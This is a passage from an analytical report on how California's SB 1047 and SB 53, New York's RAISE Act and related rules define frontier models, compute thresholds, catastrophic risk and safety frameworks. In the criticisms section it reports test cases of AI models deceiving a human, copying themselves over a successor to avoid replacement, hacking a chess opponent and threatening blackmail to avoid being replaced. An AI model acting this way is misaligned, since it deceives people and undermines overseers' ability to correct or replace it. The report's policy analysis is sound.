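The drafting also seems to have left a gap. The bill had a separate category of "covered model derivatives" for lightly modified copies, which the original developer still had to guard against. But a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 x 10^25 operations *and cost more than $10 million*. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although most fine-tuning is presumably this cheap. The drafters probably meant the cost condition to apply only to fine-tuning above the compute limit.

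### New York, Michigan and the rest

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, kept SB 1047's combined threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It also covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it picks up much of the larger one's ability. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The replacement text that Governor Hochul negotiated dropped this clause, and SB 53 never had a similar one.

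Michigan's pending HB 4668 has no operations count at all. It covers developers by how much they spend on computing.

| Text | Operations | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None |
| SB 1047 as introduced (February 2024) | 10^26 in 2024, or similar performance | None |
| SB 1047, final text (August 2024) | 10^26, or 3 x 10^25 of fine-tuning on a covered model | Over $100 million for training, over $10 million for fine-tuning |
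| RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | 10^26, or distillation from such a model | Over $100 million for training, over $5 million for distillation |
| SB 53 (September 2025), and later the New York and Illinois laws | 10^26, counting later training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties |
| Michigan HB 4668 (pending) | None | $100 million on computing in a year, with at least $5 million on one model |

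### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, which companies use heavily to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training on text.

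A company that trains a frontier model, or starts training one, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent company's revenue exceeds the threshold.

SB 53 also applies to developers who reach only the compute threshold, although people often say it covers only large developers. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that these smaller developers still have to publish a high-level transparency report. They also have to report incidents. The mistake is easy to make because the bill's subject line is "Artificial intelligence models: large developers", and the Senate's floor analysis describes incident reporting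 as a requirement for "large" developers.

Suppose a company uses 6 x 10^25 operations on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and 5 x 10^25 on later reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 x 10^26, so this is a frontier model, though pre-training alone would have left it well short. The company would fall in the upper tier if it had $600 million in revenue last year, but in the lower tier if it had $40 million and paid for the training with investors' money.

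| Duty under SB 53 | $600 million company | $40 million company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, a way to contact the company) | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
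| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | Yes | No |
| Add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report | Yes | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally | Yes | No |

The smaller company has to describe its product and report disasters, but it doesn't have to explain how it is trying to prevent them.

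Two companies could split the work. The first does the 6 x 10^25 operations of pre-training and publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The second downloads them and adds 5 x 10^25 operations of its own. The result is still a frontier model, since the total is 1.1 x 10^26. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold *themselves*. Neither company has done that, so neither appears to have any duties. Anderljung and colleagues had warned about almost exactly this case. The rule is sensibly meant to protect people who make small changes to somebody else's large model, and a court might still read it differently.

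### How good a proxy is compute?

Anderljung and colleagues relied on research into scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. More computing power produces a better model on average, but a regulator can learn little about a particular model from that relationship, which several developments have since weakened.

#### Falling prices

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, reports in *Data on AI Models* that the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year, while spending on the largest models has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio suggests that a dollar buys roughly 1.8 times as much training each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $55 million next year and $30 million the year after. This is a rough calculation, since the two trends cover somewhat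 different sets of models.

Falling chip prices would have moved models out of SB 1047's coverage, whereas they bring more companies under SB 53, mostly in its lighter tier. SB 53's approach seems better if the concern is dangerous capability, which doesn't decline with the price of chips.

#### Efficient models

xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it was still not much better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had.

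Capabilities also spread quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. The comparison is between open and closed models, not small and large ones, so it isn't direct evidence against compute thresholds. But it means a model can be well behind the leaders and still have abilities that would have counted as frontier earlier that year.

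#### Computing outside the count

SB 53 handles post-training better than a rule that counted only pre-training would, as the example above shows, but it probably still misses a lot. It counts the computing used for a model and its predecessors. The leading companies also spend heavily on experiments to find better training recipes before they commit to a large run. SB 53's definition doesn't count those experiments, though the finished model benefits from them.

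Distillation raises a similar problem. A company could train a model with 3 x 10^26 operations, keep it private, and use it to teach a smaller model that takes 4 x 10^25. If it released only the smaller model, it probably would not have to publish a transparency report for it. If the company's revenue were above $500 million, it would still need a framework because of the private model.

#### How many models are above the line

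There is no reliable public count. The model-by-model list from Epoch AI, which runs to mid-2025, has only two models estimated above 10^26 operations:

- Grok-3, at 4.6 x 10^26, an estimate that Epoch rates as high-precision.
- Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 x 10^26. Epoch calls this one speculative and thinks the true figure is probably somewhere between 5 x 10^25 and 2 x 10^26, so the model may not be over the line at all.

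A separate summary by Epoch AI adds Grok 4, the largest known training run, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in spending and hardware and projects around 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 is over 200.

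These projections include only notable models and treat versions built on the same training run as one model. California requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified version", so there could be more reports than models in Epoch's count.

Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. When companies don't disclose enough, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 x 10^25 operations. An error of that size could put the true figure as low as about 3 x 10^25 or as high as 1.4 x 10^26, on either side of the threshold. In practice, the state depends on developers to count their compute honestly.

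### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), proposes regulating companies above a certain size, regardless of how much compute any single model uses. Size could be measured by annual spending on AI research and development, for example.

Much of the evidence above supports a company-level test. Experiments, private models and distilled models all belong to a company, so the test would cover them without anyone having to decide which operations count towards which model. Some risks also come from the company as a whole. A laboratory with poor security can lose its research secrets as well as a model's weights, and it can be harmed by models that it uses internally and never releases. A company that releases a new version every few weeks also wouldn't need to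 check each time whether the rules now applied.

The strongest objection is the one California's working group raised over DeepSeek, that a small company can build a dangerous model. (Cuéllar, who co-led the group, also heads the Carnegie Endowment, so that institution's name is attached to both sides of this argument.)

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of the criticism and answer that compute is only a first filter. Developers already plan how many operations they will use before training, for engineering and budgeting reasons, so checking the threshold takes almost no extra work. Those well below 10^26 operations need not consider the law further, and closer examination, including tests for dangerous capabilities, can focus on the few that remain. This is close to the exemption that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, and it makes sense as long as a more discriminating assessment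 follows.

SB 53 adds a revenue test after the compute threshold, which makes the law a hybrid of model and company tests. Revenue is a strange choice for the company test because it measures sales, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, research spending, measures how much AI development a company does. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet would be on the lighter tier, along with the $40 million company in the earlier example. The legislature seems to have been aiming at resources rather than sales, since SB 53 directs officials to keep the definition fitted to "well-resourced frontier developers".

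Compute seems a reasonable basis for deciding who has to file paperwork, but a poor measure of which models are dangerous. The disagreement with Ball and Ramakrishnan matters more for a law like SB 1047, which would have banned the release of some models, than for one that mostly requires disclosure.

### Who can change the number

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a fixed compute threshold will go out of date, but they disagree about whether it should rise or fall. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it over time, because better algorithms make smaller models more dangerous. Epoch pointed out that regulators would have to raise it or cope with a large number of qualifying models. Either can be right, depending on whether the law is meant to cover dangerous models or only the most advanced ones.

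California has switched between these aims. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required a state office to revise the compute figures every year so that they covered the models posing "the greatest risk of enabling critical harms". The final version would have given the job to the Government Operations Agency and left the original figures in force if the agency did nothing. The agency could not have changed the $100 million condition, as Covington's blog Inside Global Tech noted when comparing its role with the Commerce Department's under Biden's order.

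Under SB 53, as under the earlier text, the definition should reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". But "frontier model" is now meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which in practice points towards raising the compute threshold.

The power is also much weaker. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature, but it can't change the definitions itself. If legislators acted promptly on the first report and passed an ordinary bill in 2027, the new threshold would take effect in January 2028. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and it left that problem to "additional legislation".

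The European Union's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, carries systemic risk, and it gives the model's developer extra duties. A company can argue that its model should be exempt from them. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria such as the model's capabilities, training data and number of users. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament and the member states can object.

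If a model trained with 8 x 10^24 operations turned out to be very good at designing pathogens, the European Commission could designate it, whereas nothing in California's SB 53 would apply to it until the legislature passed another bill. The drawback of the European approach is that a developer below the threshold can't be sure it will stay outside the rules.

The federal government has moved even further from counting operations. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models", which agencies will identify with classified benchmarks. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The scheme is voluntary. Under the Federal Register text, developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can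 give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider federal thresholds, and to align with a definition in federal law or regulation where that fits the purposes of the state law. But the department must also favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on classified tests of a model's abilities meets neither criterion well. "Frontier model" now has two official American meanings, one based on a public compute threshold and the other on classified tests, and it isn't obvious how California could adopt the federal one.

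### Verdict

In 2023, "frontier model" meant a general-purpose model that might be dangerous, whatever its size. The legal definition keeps the foundation-model part almost word for word but replaces the danger criterion with a compute threshold. The law therefore excludes efficient and distilled models below the threshold, even if they might be dangerous. Because the threshold is fixed while the industry trains larger models, in a few years the term may also cover many models that nobody would call frontier.

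The 10^26 figure began as one suggestion in an appendix, then became a temporary threshold for federal reporting that officials could replace when they had something better. It is now the legal definition, and in California only the legislature can change it.

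## From critical harm to catastrophic risk

SB 53 uses a compute threshold to determine which developers it covers and a definition of "catastrophic risk" to determine which dangers they must address. A large developer's safety framework, its risk assessments, part of the ban on misleading statements, and two of the four categories of incident that developers must report all depend on that definition.

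### What the term meant before it reached the law

AI safety writers never agreed on how bad an event has to be to count as catastrophic, but the worst case they had in mind was human extinction, the subject of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published in June 2024 by a group of current and former OpenAI employees, listed risks ranging from inequality and misinformation to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the letter at the top of its analysis of SB 1047 that month, and staff presented the bill as a response to the risk of losing control.

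Some of the dangers described in this literature would not necessarily kill anyone. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warned that people's beliefs might come to depend on whichever AI systems they talked to most, until societies could no longer agree on basic facts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the September hearing, quotes him at length, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not include persuasion.

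AI companies attached numbers to catastrophic risk. Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, also cited hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. The companies wanted to decide in advance which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards or a pause.

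President Biden's 2023 order described dangerous capabilities without any casualty figure. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model covered models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon,
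- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically,
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

All three are in SB 53, but evading control was missing from the list of harms in SB 1047.

### SB 1047's two terms

The text of SB 1047 that the State of California published in February 2024 revolved around "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to enable any of four harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model:

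1. mass casualties from a CBRN weapon,
2. at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones,
3. at least $500 million in damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a crime for a human,
4. other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out, so developers had to consider what others could turn their model into. The text already included "critical harm" as a short name for the same four harms.

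Under the February list, only the vague fourth item could cover an autonomous model that killed a hundred people but did little damage to property. By June, the bill also counted mass casualties from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, and committee staff had made "critical harm" its main term. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amendments between March and August.

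In the final version, archived by AGORA, a critical harm was one that a covered model "caused or materially enabled". A model could meet this test by giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill never defined "mass casualties", and it kept the fourth item, a catch-all. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, a guide for developers, called the catch-all potentially the most concerning part of the definition for companies.

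SB 53 has no catch-all, which makes it more predictable but leaves out some disasters. Suppose a frontier model makes an ordinary mistake in advising a dam's operators, and the resulting flood kills 500 people. No one built a weapon, the model did nothing that would be murder in a human, and it didn't escape anyone's control. SB 1047's catch-all might have covered the flood, but SB 53's definition probably doesn't, although SB 53's findings mention malfunctions as well as malicious use.

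### The numbers

New York's legislature also used "critical harm" when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but set firmer thresholds of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm also had to result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

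New York also limited developers' responsibility for harm done by another person. A developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Governor Hochul's replacement text dropped these conditions along with the term "critical harm".

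By July 2025, California was using the term "catastrophic risk." The definition in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 that month differs from the final one in several ways.

| Text | Term | People | Damage | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Hazardous capability | Mass casualties, from CBRN weapons only | At least $500 million | One incident or several related ones, for cyberattacks |
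| SB 1047, final text | Critical harm | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | A "series" allowed, for cyberattacks |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No single-incident limit |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
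| SB 53 as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident |

Most of the September amendments to SB 53 narrowed the bill, as staff said, but cutting the casualty figure from 100 to 50 broadened the definition of catastrophic risk. The staff's list of changes omits that cut. Gluck mistakenly calls 50 the "higher" threshold.

SB 53's casualty threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, though summaries often describe it as 50 deaths. An attack that killed five people and seriously injured 60 would meet it, but exactly 50 victims would not be enough. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures every year with inflation. SB 53 has no such rule, so its $1 billion damage threshold will gradually fall in real terms.

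New York and Illinois then adopted California's definition. Gluck later compared the New York and California definitions and found them identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to both.

### Reading the enacted definition

In the text archived by AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things.

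#### Foreseeable and material

SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material." In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it, and material if it is big enough to matter to a decision. The law sets no probability threshold, so developers have to choose one. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping to kill 10,000 people, one company might call that risk material and another might not.

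The risk can come from "development, storage, use, or deployment", so an unreleased model can pose a catastrophic risk, for example because somebody might steal it.

#### Materially contribute

The model doesn't have to be the only or main cause. If a terrorist group bought its own equipment and recruited its own chemists but depended on a model to solve a production problem, the model would probably have contributed materially. It probably wouldn't have if the group had only used it to translate a list of supplies.

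#### Weapons

The first item on the list is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. It isn't obvious how demanding this standard is. Gluck called it a lower bar than New York's "cause or materially enable" in the first comparison, but a relatively high standard in the second.

The companies' own policies focus on who receives the help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola et al., 2026) collects their wording. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that lets them make known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds. A model that turned a novice into a competent amateur might therefore cross both thresholds without giving the "expert-level" help that California's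 law describes.

#### Crimes and cyberattacks

The next item is conduct without meaningful human oversight or supervision that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This part of the definition changed a lot between July and September 2025. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", as well as any serious or violent felony. The final text replaced those felonies with four crimes, which don't include arson, a serious felony in California. More importantly, it dropped assistance with cyberattacks. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, then checks it and launches it against a hospital network, there is meaningful human supervision, so this part of the definition doesn't seem to apply. It probably does apply if the criminal tells an AI agent to attack hospitals and leaves it to work alone for a week.

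#### Loss of control

The last item is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The model's conduct doesn't need to be a crime, but the casualty and damage thresholds still apply. SB 1047 would have required developers to report autonomous behaviour and the escape of model weights, but neither it nor New York's first text treated loss of control as a separate harm. California's final law is therefore closer to Biden's order on this point than either bill was.

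In the September analysis, staff defended the whole list on the basis of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people already face from older technology such as search engines. The governor's working group had recommended this approach. Staff wrote that each item would previously have required expert knowledge, which is true of nerve agents but not of theft or assault. Their other reason, that models can now act with little human prompting, applies better to those crimes.

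#### Exclusions

The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Repeating a chemistry textbook therefore doesn't count, but combining scattered facts into a working plan could, since the plan itself might not be available elsewhere. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models as alternative sources, so a developer could have pointed out that a smaller, free model gave the same answer.

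The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the military lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed 200 people, the risk of those deaths would fall outside the definition. The definition has no similar exclusion for state or foreign governments.

Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model didn't materially contribute to it. A separate section excludes "loss of value of equity" from damage to property. Without this exclusion, such losses would probably count, because the law defines property as "tangible or intangible", which would probably include shares.

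SB 53 defines catastrophic risk a second time in its whistleblower chapter. The wording is almost identical but refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. An employee can therefore be protected for reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's published framework doesn't have to cover that model.

### Three cases

In one hypothetical case, a single chemical weapon attack kills 60 people. In a second, ten separate chemical weapon attacks kill ten people each. In both cases, a frontier model gives the attackers expert-level help in making the weapon, and nobody else is hurt. In a third case, a model evades its user's control, breaks into a company's systems and deletes its records, and the company's share value falls by $2 billion.

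| Case | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | Enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, 60 deaths | Probably, if 60 is "mass casualties" | No | No | Yes |
| Ten attacks, ten deaths each | Unclear | Probably | No, by one death | No |
| $2 billion fall in share value | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No |

Whether the enacted definition covers an attack can depend on the weapon. If people used a model to plan a shooting that killed 60, the definition wouldn't apply, because the weapon wasn't chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) and the model didn't act alone.

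The ten attacks kill more people in total but don't count under the enacted laws, because no single incident has more than 50 victims. But the laws don't define "incident", so if one group released the chemical in ten train stations on the same morning, a court could reasonably treat that as one incident with 100 deaths. The July text of SB 53 would have avoided the question by applying its threshold to a whole "scheme", although 100 deaths would still have been one below that threshold.

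In the third case, only the damage apart from the fall in share price counts. If restoring the records cost $300 million, the damage would be well short of $1 billion. If the model had instead stolen $1.2 billion in digital assets, that would count. The exclusion is sensible because share prices can fall by billions after bad publicity or a disappointing product, and those losses could otherwise qualify as a catastrophe.

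### Europe's wider list

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation, the use of models to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, has no counterpart in California. It is much closer to Hendrycks's worry than anything in SB 53.

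Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. A company that found its model could swing an election would have to address that risk under the Code, but in California it could leave the risk out of its framework unless the manipulation also led to one of the listed harms.

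Under the Code, companies have to judge for themselves when a social harm becomes "systemic", so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. California's numerical thresholds reduce that discretion, but some remains because "material" is undefined.

### Criticisms

#### The risks are speculative

Newsom wanted rules based on empirical evidence, and the International AI Safety Report distinguishes harms that have happened from those still under debate. According to the September analysis, deepfakes, bias and privacy violations have already done damage, while large-scale attacks and loss of control are "less-established". The law covers only these less-established harms.

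Staff answered with results from tests:

- GPT-4 pretended to be a vision-impaired person in order to get a human to solve an anti-bot puzzle.
- A model that was due to be replaced copied itself over its successor.
- Models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent.
- Claude Opus 4, told that an engineer who was having an affair would soon replace it, showed an intent to blackmail him.

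These are evidence that models can behave this way in artificial situations, not that they will cause a disaster. SB 53 also wouldn't cover one of the staff's examples, because it involved a specialised drug-design system, not a foundation model. Researchers altered the system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced 40,000 candidates within six hours.

The objection has become weaker for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues report on a test in which models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model finished it before 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since finished six of ten. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to set any number.

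#### The bar is too high

Almost all AI incidents will cause fewer than the fifty casualties in the definition. But the definition is about risk, so it can apply before anyone dies. A model that could plausibly help someone make a nerve agent poses a catastrophic risk as soon as a company finishes training it. The companies' own definitions in 2023 used far larger numbers, and Anthropic's would not clearly have included an attack that killed 60 people.

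The single-incident rule is harder to defend. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. Roughly 73 percent of this would come from common attacks such as phishing, which cause large losses in total but do not individually reach the rule's $1 billion damage threshold.

#### Everyday harms are missing

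Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 targets catastrophes rather than "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". The law therefore does not help someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring system.

Supporters can reply that other laws are better suited to those harms. SB 53's duties add to existing law without replacing it. A framework that had to cover everything from pathogens to unfair hiring might also address neither in much depth. These points seem right, but they don't explain why large-scale manipulation is missing, since it is neither an everyday harm nor clearly covered by existing law.

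### Turning the figures into thresholds

A developer can't run a test for "a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths". Anterola and colleagues tried to work out what a company could measure instead. For misuse, they estimate the expected harm each year:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of some kind a year, 10 percent succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 20 percent, the expected harm rises to $600 million, so AI has added $400 million. Anterola and colleagues add up these differences over many kinds of attack, then adjust for how the company releases the model. The risk is highest with open weights, lower with public access through the company's servers, and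 lowest with access for a few vetted customers.

The baseline estimate is $500 billion a year in cybercrime, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to limit exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under public access.

These figures warrant great caution. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and left out the ways AI helps defenders. They compare a yearly total with a legal threshold for a single incident, a mismatch they acknowledge, and use $1 billion only as a rough reference. Their estimates mostly cover people using AI to attack others, but SB 53's cyberattack clause doesn't apply when those people meaningfully supervise the AI model.

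Their firmest proposal would require extra safeguards once a model could complete the 32-step network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget. It doesn't use the $1 billion figure. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25 percent. A stricter rule would have to require several successes or a minimum rate.

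For biological weapons they measure harm in casualties, which fits the law's figure of 50 better. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If every stage had a 50 percent chance, the attack would succeed about 1.6 percent of the time. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double that to 3.1 percent, even if it didn't help with the laboratory work. They don't take the calculation further because nobody has good measurements for the later stages.

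So far, this research has produced a usable test for one kind of cyberattack and a clearer idea of what is missing for biology. It also covers the automation of AI research, which the leading companies track as a danger but SB 53's definition doesn't list.

### Verdict

The meaning of "catastrophic risk" narrowed as it entered law. The definition excludes manipulation, help with supervised cyberattacks, gradual harm, and the disasters that SB 1047's catch-all might have covered. It keeps the three dangers in Biden's order and adds loss of control as a separate risk. It doesn't mention extinction, but extinction would exceed its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. That threshold is far below the scale the companies had in mind in 2023, so the meaning became broader in this respect.

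The term's function also changed. Companies defined catastrophe to decide when they should add safeguards or stop, and SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enacted laws require a developer that finds a catastrophic risk to assess it, describe its response and follow its own framework. The developer can still release the model if its framework allows it.

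## From safety protocol to published framework

The frontier AI frameworks that large developers now have to publish began as voluntary policies. AI companies wrote the first ones in 2023 to commit in advance to the safeguards they would need if a model turned out to be dangerous.

### The company policies of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and attached security measures and limits on release to each level. Anthropic promised that if tests showed a model had reached the next level, for example because it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have that level's safeguards ready before releasing the model. If the company couldn't get them ready in time, it would pause training.

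OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The company would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. After adding safeguards, it would not release a model that still rated high or continue developing one that still rated critical.

Both policies rely on the same kind of if-then promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the ideal form as two linked measurements, one of the model's risk and one of how well the safeguards work. When risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too, and if they can't, the company pauses.

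Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous once it helps beginners complete 40 percent of the steps in a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen. It promises not to release such a model unless its filters block at least 99 percent of requests for that kind of help. A new model scores 45 percent, and the filters block 90 percent. The company now has to improve the filters or hold the model back, regardless of what its competitors do.

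In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies turned this approach into a shared promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't bring the risks below those thresholds. More companies signed later. The commitments were not legally binding, and not every company kept them. Stelling and colleagues found published frameworks from twelve companies. Another six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had signed without publishing one, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

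### SB 1047: a protocol the state could judge

SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced between the first company policies and the Seoul summit, required a written safety and security protocol before a developer started training a covered model. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set conditions for what it contained. Among other things, the protocol had to

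- set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm,
- state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them,
- describe a testing procedure, including how it dealt with changes that people might make to the model after training,
- say when the developer would shut the model down.

The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of seeing that everyone implemented the protocol "as written".

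Reasonable care is a general legal standard, roughly what a sensible person would do in the same position. If the Attorney General had sued, the court could have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer could have followed a poor protocol exactly and still lost. The comparison with other companies would also have raised the standard over time, because a protocol that was good enough one year might have looked inadequate after competitors improved theirs.

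"Full shutdown" meant that the developer stopped training the model and stopped running every copy it controlled. It did not cover copies others had downloaded, which limited its value for open-weight models like Meta's. The developer also had to consider whether switching a model off might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Under the release ban, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and could use it in-house only for training, evaluation or complying with the law. A company that thought a model too dangerous to sell could not have used it in its own research.

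Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement of compliance that included an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance with all of these duties every year, under rules written by a state agency, and the developer would have published a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

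### New York's first text

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, kept the core of SB 1047. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) lists a safety and security protocol with an annual review, safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and a ban on deploying a model that would create such a risk. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers also had to publish a redacted protocol, show the Attorney General the full version on request, and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The act did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

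An earlier print of the bill on the New York State Senate's website also required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The version that passed seems to have dropped both.

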